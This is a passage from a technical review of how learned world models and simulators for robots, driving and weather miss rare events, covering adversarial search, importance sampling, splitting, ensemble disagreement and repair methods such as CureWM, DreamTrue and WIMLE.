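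For a larger test, Seo and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator of a robot arm on both successes and failures. They gave it the actions from 100 real failures and had people judge the videos. With StressDream, the simulator reproduced 94% of the failures, up from 54% without it. It also showed failures for some actions that had succeeded in reality. Seo and colleagues argue that many of those actions were risky and had succeeded by luck, which is plausible but hard to check from one real outcome per action.

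The search did provide useful information about risk. Seo and colleagues retrained a robot policy on successful demonstrations, giving a tenth of the normal weight to those that the search could turn into failures. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials per task.

### Finding an event does not give its rate

Like a crash generated on request, a video found by StressDream doesn't show how often the simulator would produce the event without the search. The penalty on unusual noise doesn't solve this. Suppose a collision appears only if the noise lies at least 6 standard deviations out in one direction, which happens about once in a billion samples. Moving the noise 6 units in that direction changes its length from 960 to about 960.02, while the length of ordinary noise varies by about 0.7. The penalty would treat this noise as ordinary, and the search would return a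 convincing video of a collision that the simulator would almost never generate in normal use.

Searches in weather models have the same limit. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. The paper searched for a small change to the weather of 22 September 2022 that would send Hurricane Fiona into the US east coast two days later, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. After 1,000 steps, the search produced a storm with a central pressure of 919 hPa, deeper than Sandy's 940 hPa. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close.

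Hakim and Agrawal state that their method gives no probability for such a storm. The storm's strength also depended on how large a change they allowed. When they made the penalty on large changes ten times as strong, the pressure fell only to 950 hPa.

A failed search proves even less, because StressDream searches only near its starting noise. In the driving simulator, two random noise vectors typically lie about 1,360 units apart, and the search moved the noise much less than that. The search can also fail because the judge misread the description. When a simulator generates a long video in segments, StressDream optimises one segment at a time, so it may miss an accident that depends on an unusual event in an early segment.

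A failed search is stronger evidence that a simulator lacks an event if the same search succeeds in a comparable simulator. Seo and colleagues tried to steer two versions of their driving simulator toward a collision. The search produced a collision in the version fine-tuned on collision videos but not in the original, where in one example the other car vanished. Even after the search, the original's videos matched the collision description less well than random videos from the fine-tuned version. This is good evidence that the original lacked collisions, although a search can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

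### Importance sampling on the ramp

An engineer can measure how often a simulator produces an event by making the event common and then correcting for the change. This is importance sampling, the method behind the weights for dangerous lane changes described earlier. It works as follows for the ramp simulator in which the robot slips once in 50,000 steps.

The engineer makes an altered copy of the simulator in which the robot slips once in 100 steps, and runs many crossings in it. For each crossing that ends in a slip, the engineer calculates a weight: the probability of that exact crossing in the original simulator divided by its probability in the altered one. Each of these two probabilities is the product of the probabilities of all the steps in the crossing. The engineer then adds up the weights and divides by the total number of crossings, including those without a slip, to get the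 original simulator's slip rate per crossing.

| Step at which the robot slips | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000200 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |
| 50 | 0.0000200 | 0.0061 | 0.0033 |
| 100 | 0.0000200 | 0.0037 | 0.0054 |

Of 1,000 altered crossings, about 634 end in a slip. Their weights average 0.00315 and add up to about 2. Dividing by the 1,000 crossings gives an estimated rate of 0.2% per crossing, which is correct for this simulator. The typical random error is about 3% of the estimate. To get the same precision without importance sampling, the engineer would have to simulate about 700,000 crossings.

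As with the lane changes, the result is the simulator's own slip rate, which is far below a real robot's rate of 9.5% of crossings.

### When the altered simulator misses part of the event

Importance sampling can fail without a visible sign. Suppose a robot falls in two ways, by slipping or by tripping, and the simulator produces each in 1 run in 10,000. The engineer's alteration raises slips to 1 run in 10 but lowers trips to 1 in 10 million. In 10,000 altered runs, there are then about 1,000 slips, each with a weight of 0.001, and almost certainly no trips. The estimated rate of falls is 1 in 10,000, which is half the correct value.

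About one such set in 1,000 will include a trip. That trip has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 10%, which is 500 times too high. The method is correct on average over all possible sets, but nearly every set gives the same wrong answer.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. To estimate how often a language model produces a specified rare output, they change its parameters through training that makes the output more likely. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original at each token. The estimate is difficult for long outputs because the importance weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token. A ratio that is off by 5% at each of 100 tokens changes the weight by a factor of 131.

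The training program adjusts the penalty according to the effective sample size, which is high when the observed weights are similar and low when a few dominate. This measure detects unstable weights but may not detect that part of the event is missing. In the example with two kinds of fall, all 1,000 observed slips have equal weights, so the effective sample size for the observed falls is as high as possible.

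Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in language models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the cost of training. With 128 samples per estimate, the smaller model's 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Estimates this accurate can show that an event is a thousand times too rare, but not that a slip rate is half what it should be.

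The method might suit simulated chatbot customers, which are also language models. An engineer could use it to estimate how often a simulated customer gives up, although Yang and colleagues did not test this. Many video simulators don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate the weights.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting leaves the simulator unchanged and copies the most promising runs instead. Suppose a robot falls only after its tilt has passed 10°, 20° and 30°, and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next. The chance of a fall is then

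(1/10)⁴ = 1 in 10,000.

An engineer who doesn't know this starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of the roughly 100 that reach 10°. The engineer then starts ten new runs from each saved state, and about 100 of these reach 20°. Two more rounds produce about 100 falls from 4,000 partial runs, whereas 4,000 ordinary runs would produce 0.4 falls on average. The estimated probability of a fall is the product of the fractions measured in the four rounds. Many of the falls share the same early steps, so the estimate is less precise than one based on 100 independent falls.

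The copies must also diverge from each other. Random transitions make this happen automatically, but in a deterministic simulator the engineer has to disturb each copy slightly. Splitting also requires the event to build up in some way. If a robot slips without warning, the engineer can't tell from earlier states which runs to copy.

### A learned model that guides a physics model

In a complex system, it is hard to tell which runs are likely to produce the rare event. Today's temperature, for example, is a poor predictor of a heat wave weeks away. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned weather model to select the promising runs. It tests this method, called AI+RES, on PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that needs little enough computation to be run tens of thousands of times for comparison.

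The learned model was trained on 100 simulated years from PlaSim. Each experiment started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July to find extreme heat in the first week of August. Every five days, the learned model made 100 quick forecasts from each run. After the runs had time to diverge, those with hotter forecasts received more copies, and some with cooler forecasts were stopped. If a run continues as two copies on average, each copy counts half as much in the final estimate.

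| Method | Simulated summers | Result for seven-day heat waves |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim alone | 50,000 | Reference |
| PlaSim guided by the learned model | 400 | Accurate up to 1-in-50,000-year events |
| PlaSim alone | 400 | Accurate up to about 1-in-50-year events |
| PlaSim guided by current temperature | 400 | Stops getting hotter beyond about 1-in-100-year events |
| Learned model alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for events expected once a decade |

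The guided results are the median of ten experiments. For heat waves expected once in 10,000 years, guidance reduced the computation needed by a factor of more than 100 on most measures. The exception was the precision of the estimated probability in France, where the reduction peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues think this drop is mostly due to sampling error.

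The learned model got both the average temperature and its variability wrong, yet it was good enough to rank PlaSim's runs. PlaSim calculated all the weather that entered the estimate, so a poor ranking makes the method less efficient but doesn't introduce a bias of its own. The comparison between the first and last rows resembles the one Sun and colleagues proposed after their cyclone experiment. AI+RES could make such comparisons possible for physics models that need more computation, because it gives a reference for the tail without tens of thousands of full simulations.

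That reference is only as accurate as the physics model. Lancelin and colleagues note that their study doesn't address how well PlaSim's extremes match real ones. Splitting also requires a reference environment that a program can pause, copy and restart, so it can be used with a physics engine for a walking robot but not with a real robot or street.

### Disagreement between models

Some warning signs require no example of the event. The most common is disagreement within an ensemble of models trained for the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the usual formula for M models:

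u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²,

where f_m is the prediction of model m and μ is the average prediction. Models tend to disagree where they have little data. With enough data they agree even if the outcome is random, as Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, point out. That makes disagreement useful for deciding where to explore, but it can hide a rare event. Five models trained on squared error would all predict a tilt of 0.9° for the robot that falls 1% of the time. They would agree perfectly, and none would ever show a fall.

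In 2020, two methods used disagreement to protect a policy from a simulator's errors. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward, as in the walking-robot simulator described earlier:

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL instead ends the simulated episode with a large penalty when the models disagree too much. The idea is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to policies for real robots.

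*MOPO* proves that its policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where u is small, provided u is large wherever the simulator is wrong. The ramp has an apparent advantage of 10 units over 100 steps, so the penalty would have to average at least 0.1 per step to cancel it. If all the models predict that the ramp is safe, the penalty is close to zero and the policy takes the ramp.

Liu, Peng and colleagues use disagreement as a filter, discarding a simulated rollout if the models disagree unusually strongly on too many of its steps. This could remove rare events that the simulator does produce, since a robot that has just fallen, for example, is in states with little data. In a driving test, their agent travelled 28% further than the standard agent it was based on, but scored 25% higher on a measure of crash intensity. The method also rewarded exploration, so the test doesn't isolate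 the effect of the filter.

### Models that share the same gap

The main objection to using disagreement as a detector is that models trained on the same recording can all be wrong in the same way. Let y be the correct value, c the error that all the models share, and e_m the individual error of model m. The prediction of model m is then y + c + e_m. The average prediction is y + c + ē, where ē is the average individual error, so the difference between them is

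e_m − ē.

The shared error c cancels out of the disagreement between models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this argument for groups of automatic judges, concluding that their disagreement can't reveal a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions. The same algebra applies to simulators. If a recording of the ramp has no slips, five models may all put the slip probability near 1 in 50,000. Their estimates then differ by a few in a million, but all are too low by almost 1 in 1,000.

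Training each model on a different random sample of the recording helps only if the recording contains the event. If each sample has as many steps as the recording and can include the same step more than once, a single recorded slip appears in about 63% of the samples. With five models, there is an 89% chance that some train on the slip and others don't, which may make them disagree.

*Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate people's answers to questions and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all of them. Disagreement among the models still helped identify invalid estimates of differences. The models disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one 87% of the time. Disagreement was clearly worse at identifying invalid estimates of absolute levels, which is less encouraging for detecting missing events because an event's frequency is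 a level.

The objection is strongest for states that the recording covers well. If the recorded robot never climbed the ramp, each model has to extrapolate there, and the models may do so differently. Their disagreement would then be a useful warning, but they may also agree, and the size of any disagreement can be misleading. Singh found with the walking robot that even five separately trained models were far too confident, although they were better calibrated than five that shared most of a network.

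*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested how well disagreement ranks a simulator's errors on a simulated running robot. For five models of one type, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 under actions from a trained policy but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, under random actions. In these models, disagreement was least informative in the unfamiliar situations where a warning would be most useful. Two other types of model had correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 across a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations, so the result depends on the model.

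Long rollouts can also return to familiar states by mistake. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that ensemble disagreement was high when a rollout began in an unfamiliar state. The simulated states then drifted toward regions with plenty of training data, where disagreement dropped even as the error grew. A robot that should have fallen might therefore resume normal walking in the simulator, and the low disagreement would give no sign of the error.

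An engineer can avoid part of this problem by starting the simulator in the states that would follow the missing event. Rollouts from a slip-free simulator never reach a tilt of 40°, but the engineer can start the simulated robot at that tilt and measure disagreement over the first few steps. High disagreement would show that the simulator is unreliable after a slip. Even if disagreement is low, the simulator could still produce slips at the wrong rate.

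### Surprise and novelty

Surprise compares a prediction with what happened. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues measure it as the KL divergence between a model's belief about the current state after an observation and its prediction of that state beforehand. In their driving and navigation tests, surprise grew as they added noise to the sensors. It should also be high when a real robot slips and the model gave slips almost no probability. But measuring surprise requires a real observation, so it can reveal that the model omits an event only after that event has happened.

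Zollicoffer and colleagues use surprise to identify faulty sensors. If some of an agent's sensors produce unusually high surprise, the agent ignores them. An agent with only one sensor uses a related measure, how poorly the model reconstructs the image, and switches to the model's prediction when that measure is too high. The method made agents more robust to glare, blocked views and other interference. The tests didn't include real but rare events. If the model has never learned that robots slip, the agent might mistake a real slip for a sensor fault and carry on as if it were still upright.

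Novelty detection measures how far a state is from the training data. In Vakalis's tests it ranked errors less well than disagreement did, even though it seems well suited to gaps in a recording. Its correlations were 0.52 and 0.14 for the two types of model where disagreement reached 0.78 and 0.42. Combining the two signals with a formula chosen on the first type of model gave slightly worse rankings than disagreement alone. Novelty detection also can't flag a slip that is missing from an otherwise well-recorded ramp, because every state before the slip is familiar.

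### Three signals for video simulators

Hansen and Wang ran the broadest test of such signals. They trained a simulator with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games, then tested three signals that need neither labels nor extra training.

The first signal measures how much the predicted latent state changes when the program decodes it into an image and encodes that image again. A large change suggests a scene unlike those in the training data. The second signal measures how much the predicted result keeps changing during the later denoising steps. The third measures how much the results vary when the program repeats the prediction from the same past and action with different random noise. Scenes with a lot of movement raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the usual amount of movement.

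They compared the signals with the simulator's actual errors on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. They measured quality as the improvement in picture accuracy over a video that repeats the last frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with quality, so higher signals tended to accompany worse rollouts. Because the sequences came from 200 tasks, part of that correlation may reflect how hard each task was rather than how rollouts of the same task varied in quality.

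The study measured errors in the pictures, not the absence of events, and the third signal can favour a simulator that omits events. For the robot that falls 1% of the time, repeated predictions from a correct simulator have a standard deviation of about 9° in tilt. Predictions from a simulator that never produces a fall have a standard deviation close to zero, so that simulator looks more reliable. The first signal would not reveal the problem either, because a picture of an upright robot is ordinary.

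The signals are more useful for finding gaps in the recording. In four tasks that Hansen and Wang mapped, the first signal was highest where the recording had few examples, especially near the edges of the area the recording covered. An engineer could use such a map to decide where to run the real robot next, and any falls recorded there would allow a direct comparison of rates.

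## Experiments that put the missing events back

Trying to restore a missing event also tests the explanation for its absence. Adding the right data should bring the event back if the training data lacked it, and changing the training objective should do so if the objective is to blame. Earlier attempts gave mixed results. Raising the sampling temperature brought back the fireballs in *Doom*, but examples did not teach the game programs a missing rule, and the ANYmal simulators trained on 6 million transitions produced too many falls.

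### Replaying successes with deliberate mistakes

*World Models Dream of Success* presents CureWM, a way to repair a released robot simulator without changing its design or training objective. CureWM takes a recording of the robot succeeding and changes the actions from some point onward. It might loosen the grip, tilt the wrist or open the gripper too early, each at several strengths. The robot then carries out every altered sequence, in a physics simulator or on hardware, to check which ones actually fail. CureWM then fine-tunes the learned simulator on the failures, the altered runs that still succeeded, and the original training data.

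The paper gives a simple argument for this procedure. Suppose the robot always takes the same action π(s) in state s. For any predictor f(s, a), there is another predictor, h(s) = f(s, π(s)), that ignores the action and fits the recording equally well. The model can therefore fit its data perfectly without learning what a different action would do. Now suppose the recording contains one success and one failure from the same state, after different actions. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same chance of success. Its loss is lowest when it predicts 50%, and that loss is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, per run. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. The argument proves that a model could ignore actions, but it doesn't prove that trained networks do.

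### Fewer failures scored as successes

The main test used Cosmos Policy, a network that chooses actions, predicts the resulting images, and gives each action sequence a value that should be high if the task is likely to succeed. The researchers added 242 failures and 580 successes to 2,000 official training runs for LIBERO. The additions all came from altered runs in LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four task collections. They also trained a baseline network for the same number of steps on the official runs alone.

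The next table compares the two on new altered runs. "Optimism" is the share of real failures with a value above 0.5, and a false alarm is a real success with a value of 0.5 or less. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so an area of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task collection | Optimism, baseline → CureWM | False alarms | Area under the ROC curve |
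|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

The 30% on LIBERO-Goal was the best of four training runs, which averaged 38% and went as high as 43%. Even so, the network clearly became better at distinguishing failures from successes there, and some of the improvement carried over to two collections whose altered runs were not in its training data.

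LIBERO-10 shows why optimism alone is a bad measure. The network gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures there and to fewer than 1% of successes. It gave almost everything a low value and could not tell failures from successes. A simulator that predicts failure everywhere is no better for training a policy than one that never predicts it, because in both cases the policy's choices make no difference to the predicted outcome.

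In another experiment, the researchers deliberately produced this kind of pessimism by labelling all the altered runs as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, optimism fell to 10%, lower than CureWM's 17%, so an engineer who checked only those failures would have preferred this repair. But it was worse than CureWM, because the average value of successful actions also fell, to 0.147, and optimism on new failures was 58%.

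The improvement also varied by type of mistake. For a loose grip, the area under the curve rose from 0.45 to 0.86, but for a gripper that shook during contact it stayed at about 0.5. When the researchers left wrist tilts out of the training data, optimism about wrist tilts fell slightly on one set of runs and rose from 58% to 70% on another. Engineers therefore can't count on this method to restore a kind of failure they didn't include.

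The predicted images improved less than the values. On 231 of the failures, optimism in the values fell from 73% to 28%, while the share of predicted images that looked more like success than failure fell only from 56% to 45%. A policy that acts on simulated images would still see success in many cases that should end in failure.

### Why more failures were not enough

The baseline's 2,000 official runs included 300 failures, so a shortage of failures alone can't explain its optimism. Repeating those 300 to create 822 extra training examples left optimism at 78%.

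The researchers also ran the original policy 8,000 times and collected 238 new failures. They compared 140 of these with 140 failures from altered runs, keeping the number of failures per task, the successful runs and the training time the same.

| Training data | Average value of failures | Average value of successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official runs only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
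| With the policy's own failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With failures from altered runs | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered both values by similar amounts, so they mostly made the network's estimates more pessimistic. The altered runs mainly lowered the value of failures. This fits the argument that a network needs training data showing different actions taken from the same state.

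However, the test favoured the altered runs, because the test failures came from the same procedure as those runs. The two kinds of failure also differed in timing and type. A fairer test would include new failures by the policy itself, because a simulator has to predict these when that policy runs in it.

Several other methods rely on such failures. *WMPO* (2025) fine-tunes its simulator on real runs of the policy before training that policy further. *VLAW* (2026) alternates between updating the simulator with real runs and updating the policy with simulated ones. Repeating the simulator update makes sense because an improved policy reaches new states and makes different mistakes. *WorldGuide* combines both sources, taking obvious mistakes from disturbed runs in a physics simulator and failures that come close to success from half-trained policies.

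### The same repair on a physical robot

The researchers repeated the CureWM experiment with Ctrl-World, a video simulator, and a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They fine-tuned one copy of Ctrl-World on 90 failures, 24 altered successes and 31 ordinary successes, and a baseline on only the 31 ordinary successes. For each new failing action sequence, they checked whether the predicted images were closer to a recorded success or to the recorded failure.

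In two rounds with 30 failing sequences in total, the baseline's predictions looked like successes for 27 sequences and the repaired simulator's for 10. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Adding only the 24 altered successes to the baseline's data did not reduce its bias toward predicting success in the first round, so the failures seem to have mattered. But the repaired simulator also trained on 145 different runs, compared with the baseline's 31, and the greater variety may have helped.

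Three people also judged videos from the first round without knowing which simulator had made them. In the unrepaired simulator's videos, they classified 8 of 15 failing sequences as successes and recognised three of the five successful ones. In the repaired simulator's videos, they classified no failing sequences as successes and recognised all five successful ones. This suggests that the repair didn't simply bias the simulator towards failure, although five successes are very few. The repair did not carry over from cups to cubes, and fixing the simulator for cubes required failures recorded with cubes.

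### Penalising videos that break physics

CureWM requires a robot or physics simulator to carry out every altered action. *DreamTrue* avoids this by training on generated videos whose true outcomes are unknown. The researchers changed the end points of recorded arm movements and had the learned simulator generate videos of the results. Some errors are visible without a real video for comparison, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. People labelled such defects in generated videos, and a judge network learned from their labels. Reinforcement learning then trained the learned simulator to produce videos in which the judge detected fewer defects.

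On 160 test sequences, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%. Human raters assessed these videos, so the simulator hadn't merely learned to exploit the judge's errors. But this method can't correct how often an event occurs. If a cup slips from a certain grip in 30% of real attempts, a simulator in which it never slips can still produce a plausible video every time.

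DreamTrue was also fairly accurate at predicting how often policies succeed. The researchers ran four policies in RoboTwin and gave the recorded actions to DreamTrue and Ctrl-World. Over 24 combinations of policy, task and setting, DreamTrue's predicted success rate was off by 7.08 percentage points on average and Ctrl-World's by 12.92. Of 144 failed runs, DreamTrue showed 12 as successes and Ctrl-World showed 26. The two simulators differ in design and training data, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the repair. Measuring that effect would require the same test on DreamTrue before its reinforcement learning.

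### Failures from a physics simulator

In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared versions of their ProWorld simulator with and without added failures. ProWorld is a video simulator that also predicts the robot's joint positions. To create the failures, they replayed successful runs in GenieSim, a physics simulator, with the arm moved slightly off course. If the object barely rose, they recorded a missed grasp. These failures made up 10% of the data for fine-tuning ProWorld.

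They then ran three fixed policies on four tasks in ProWorld and on a real robot. The table shows the success rates predicted by straight lines fitted to the 12 results.

| Real success rate | ProWorld without the failure data | ProWorld with the failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% |
| 100% | 94% | 93% |

Predicted success fell most for the policies that failed most in reality, as it should after a repair. A general bias toward predicting failure would have lowered every rate by a similar amount. ProWorld still overestimated the success of poor policies. The correlation between real and simulated success rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, which could easily be chance with 12 data points.

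### What a 10% share does to a 0.1% event

Giving a rare event more than its natural share of the training data, or oversampling it, helps a network learn an event that would otherwise contribute very little to the loss. But a network trained on likelihood learns the frequencies in its training data. Suppose an event with a true rate of 0.1% makes up 10% of the training examples. Its odds rise from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. If the engineers chose the extra examples at random from all occurrences of the event, the same factor applies in every situation:

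learned odds = 111 × true odds.

| True probability in a given situation | Probability the simulator learns |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 92.5% |

On the ramp, the robot would slip on one step in ten instead of one in 1,000. Nearly every simulated crossing would end in a slip, and the expected loss would be almost 200 instead of 19. A policy trained in this simulator would avoid the ramp, which is the right choice when the ramp saves 10 units. If the ramp saved 50 units, it would be the better route by about 31, but in the simulator it would appear worse by about 150.

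Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by its true share divided by its training share. Slips get a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, and ordinary steps get 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11. The weighted loss is then lowest when the network predicts slips at their true rate of 0.1%. A batch of 256 steps now contains about 26 slips with small weights, instead of one slip with full weight every four batches. This makes the updates steadier. But slips contribute as little to the total loss as they did before oversampling, so the network may still take a long time to learn them.

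Engineers can instead train on the oversampled data and divide the learned odds of a slip by 111 afterwards. Many video simulators don't give explicit odds, but a program can get the same effect by redrawing. Whenever the simulator produces a slip, the program keeps it with probability 1/111 and otherwise draws a new next state. A similar filter corrected the crash rate of the simulated roundabout. Redrawing requires a reliable way to recognise slips, and all these corrections require an estimate of the true rate.

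None of them adds information about slips. If copies of ten recorded slips make up a tenth of 100,000 training examples, the network sees each slip 1,000 times and may memorise its details.

Oversampling a situation is safer than oversampling an outcome. If engineers show the network every ramp step ten times as often, whether or not the robot slips, slips still make up 0.1% of ramp steps. Hansen and Wang similarly sampled their 200 tasks equally, because the 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the data and the 20 with the fewest supplied only 0.7%. The simulator's videos became more accurate and depended more on the robot's actions. Changing the loss weights instead worked less well.

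CureWM keeps altered runs whether they succeed or fail, so its data can be used to measure how often each mistake causes a failure. Wang and colleagues put only missed grasps in their failure set. If a certain shift of the arm causes a miss half the time and only the misses enter the training data, the simulator will learn that the shift always causes a miss.

### An objective that covers every outcome

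*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective instead of the data. For each recorded transition, the simulator makes several predictions from different random noise, and training pulls only the closest one toward the recorded outcome. A recorded fall therefore pulls one prediction toward "fallen" and leaves the others alone, whereas squared error would pull them all toward an average.

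This encourages the simulator to cover every recorded outcome, but not at the right rate. Suppose it can produce only the two tilts of 0° and 90°, and the real robot falls with probability p. If the simulator makes m predictions and each is a fall with probability q, a recorded fall adds to the loss only when all m predictions are upright, and a recorded upright step only when all m are falls. The expected loss is proportional to

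p(1 − q)^m + (1 − p)q^m,

and is lowest when

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/(m − 1)).

With two predictions, q equals p. WIMLE uses four, which has the same effect here as a sampling temperature of 3 and raises a 1% chance of a fall to 18%. A real simulator can also produce states in between, so 18% is only an illustration, but the objective can make rare outcomes too common.

WIMLE also gives simulated steps less weight in policy training when their predictions vary widely, and these may include steps with a real risk of falling. In principle this doesn't hide the risk, because the weight depends on the state and action, not on whether the robot falls in that rollout. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that such weights leave the ideal value estimate unchanged.

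The WIMLE study trained policies on a mix of real transitions and short rollouts for 40 simulated control tasks. The clearest test of the objective replaced WIMLE's simulator with an otherwise identical one that predicts a single bell curve. On a humanoid running task, the policy trained with WIMLE earned significantly more reward than the one trained with the replacement. This is evidence that keeping outcomes separate can help a policy, but it doesn't show that the objective restores rare events, because the study measured only reward and task success, and falls are probably common while a humanoid learns to run.

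### Effects on the agent

CureWM has not yet improved control. Cosmos Policy chooses actions with the same network that predicts their results, so the researchers could check whether the repair changed its behaviour. Average success on LIBERO was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% for the baseline. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, brief training on altered grasps reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The network may have partly learned to imitate the failed actions, since success rose to 20 of 30 when the researchers stopped training it to reproduce them. A simulator separate from the policy wouldn't have this problem.

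*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) tested a policy trained entirely inside the repaired simulator to push a block to a target position. Adding 8,000 failed runs to the simulator's data reduced the false successes it showed under noisy actions, and the best policy's success rate rose from 20.5% to 22.5%. Giving the same failures to a policy that learned by imitation lowered its success rate from 15.1% to 13.6%. The gain from the repair is small, but both changes are in the expected direction.

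*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports higher success in simulation and on real robots after training in a simulator whose own training data covered a wider range of actions. Its method, WorldSync, also changed how the simulator represents and learns from actions, so the result can't be attributed to the data alone.

More data can also make an agent worse. Hansen and Wang collected 50 new runs for each of ten unfamiliar tasks, fine-tuned their simulator on them, and used it to plan actions. The average score was 0.276 before fine-tuning. It fell to 0.228 with data from random actions and to 0.163 with data from a robot that did nothing. It rose to 0.325 when they used one of their warning signals to choose what to record, and to 0.362 with expert or human play. With only three test episodes per task, the smaller differences are uncertain.

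| Repair | What the researchers tested | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| CureWM | Predictions, and control by the same network | No gain, and some losses |
| DreamTrue | Predictions only | Not tested |
| ProWorld's failure data | Predicted success of fixed policies | Not tested |
| Failed block-pushing runs | A policy trained in the simulator | Success up from 20.5% to 22.5% |
| WorldSync | Policies improved with the simulator | Higher success, including on real robots |
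| New runs for unfamiliar tasks | Planning with the simulator | Better or worse, depending on the data |
| WIMLE's objective | A policy trained partly on rollouts | Higher reward |

None of these experiments counted how often the resulting agent had a particular rare accident. Most of the failures they restored were common or deliberately caused, so they don't show whether the same repairs would work for a rare event such as a slip that happens once in 1,000 steps.
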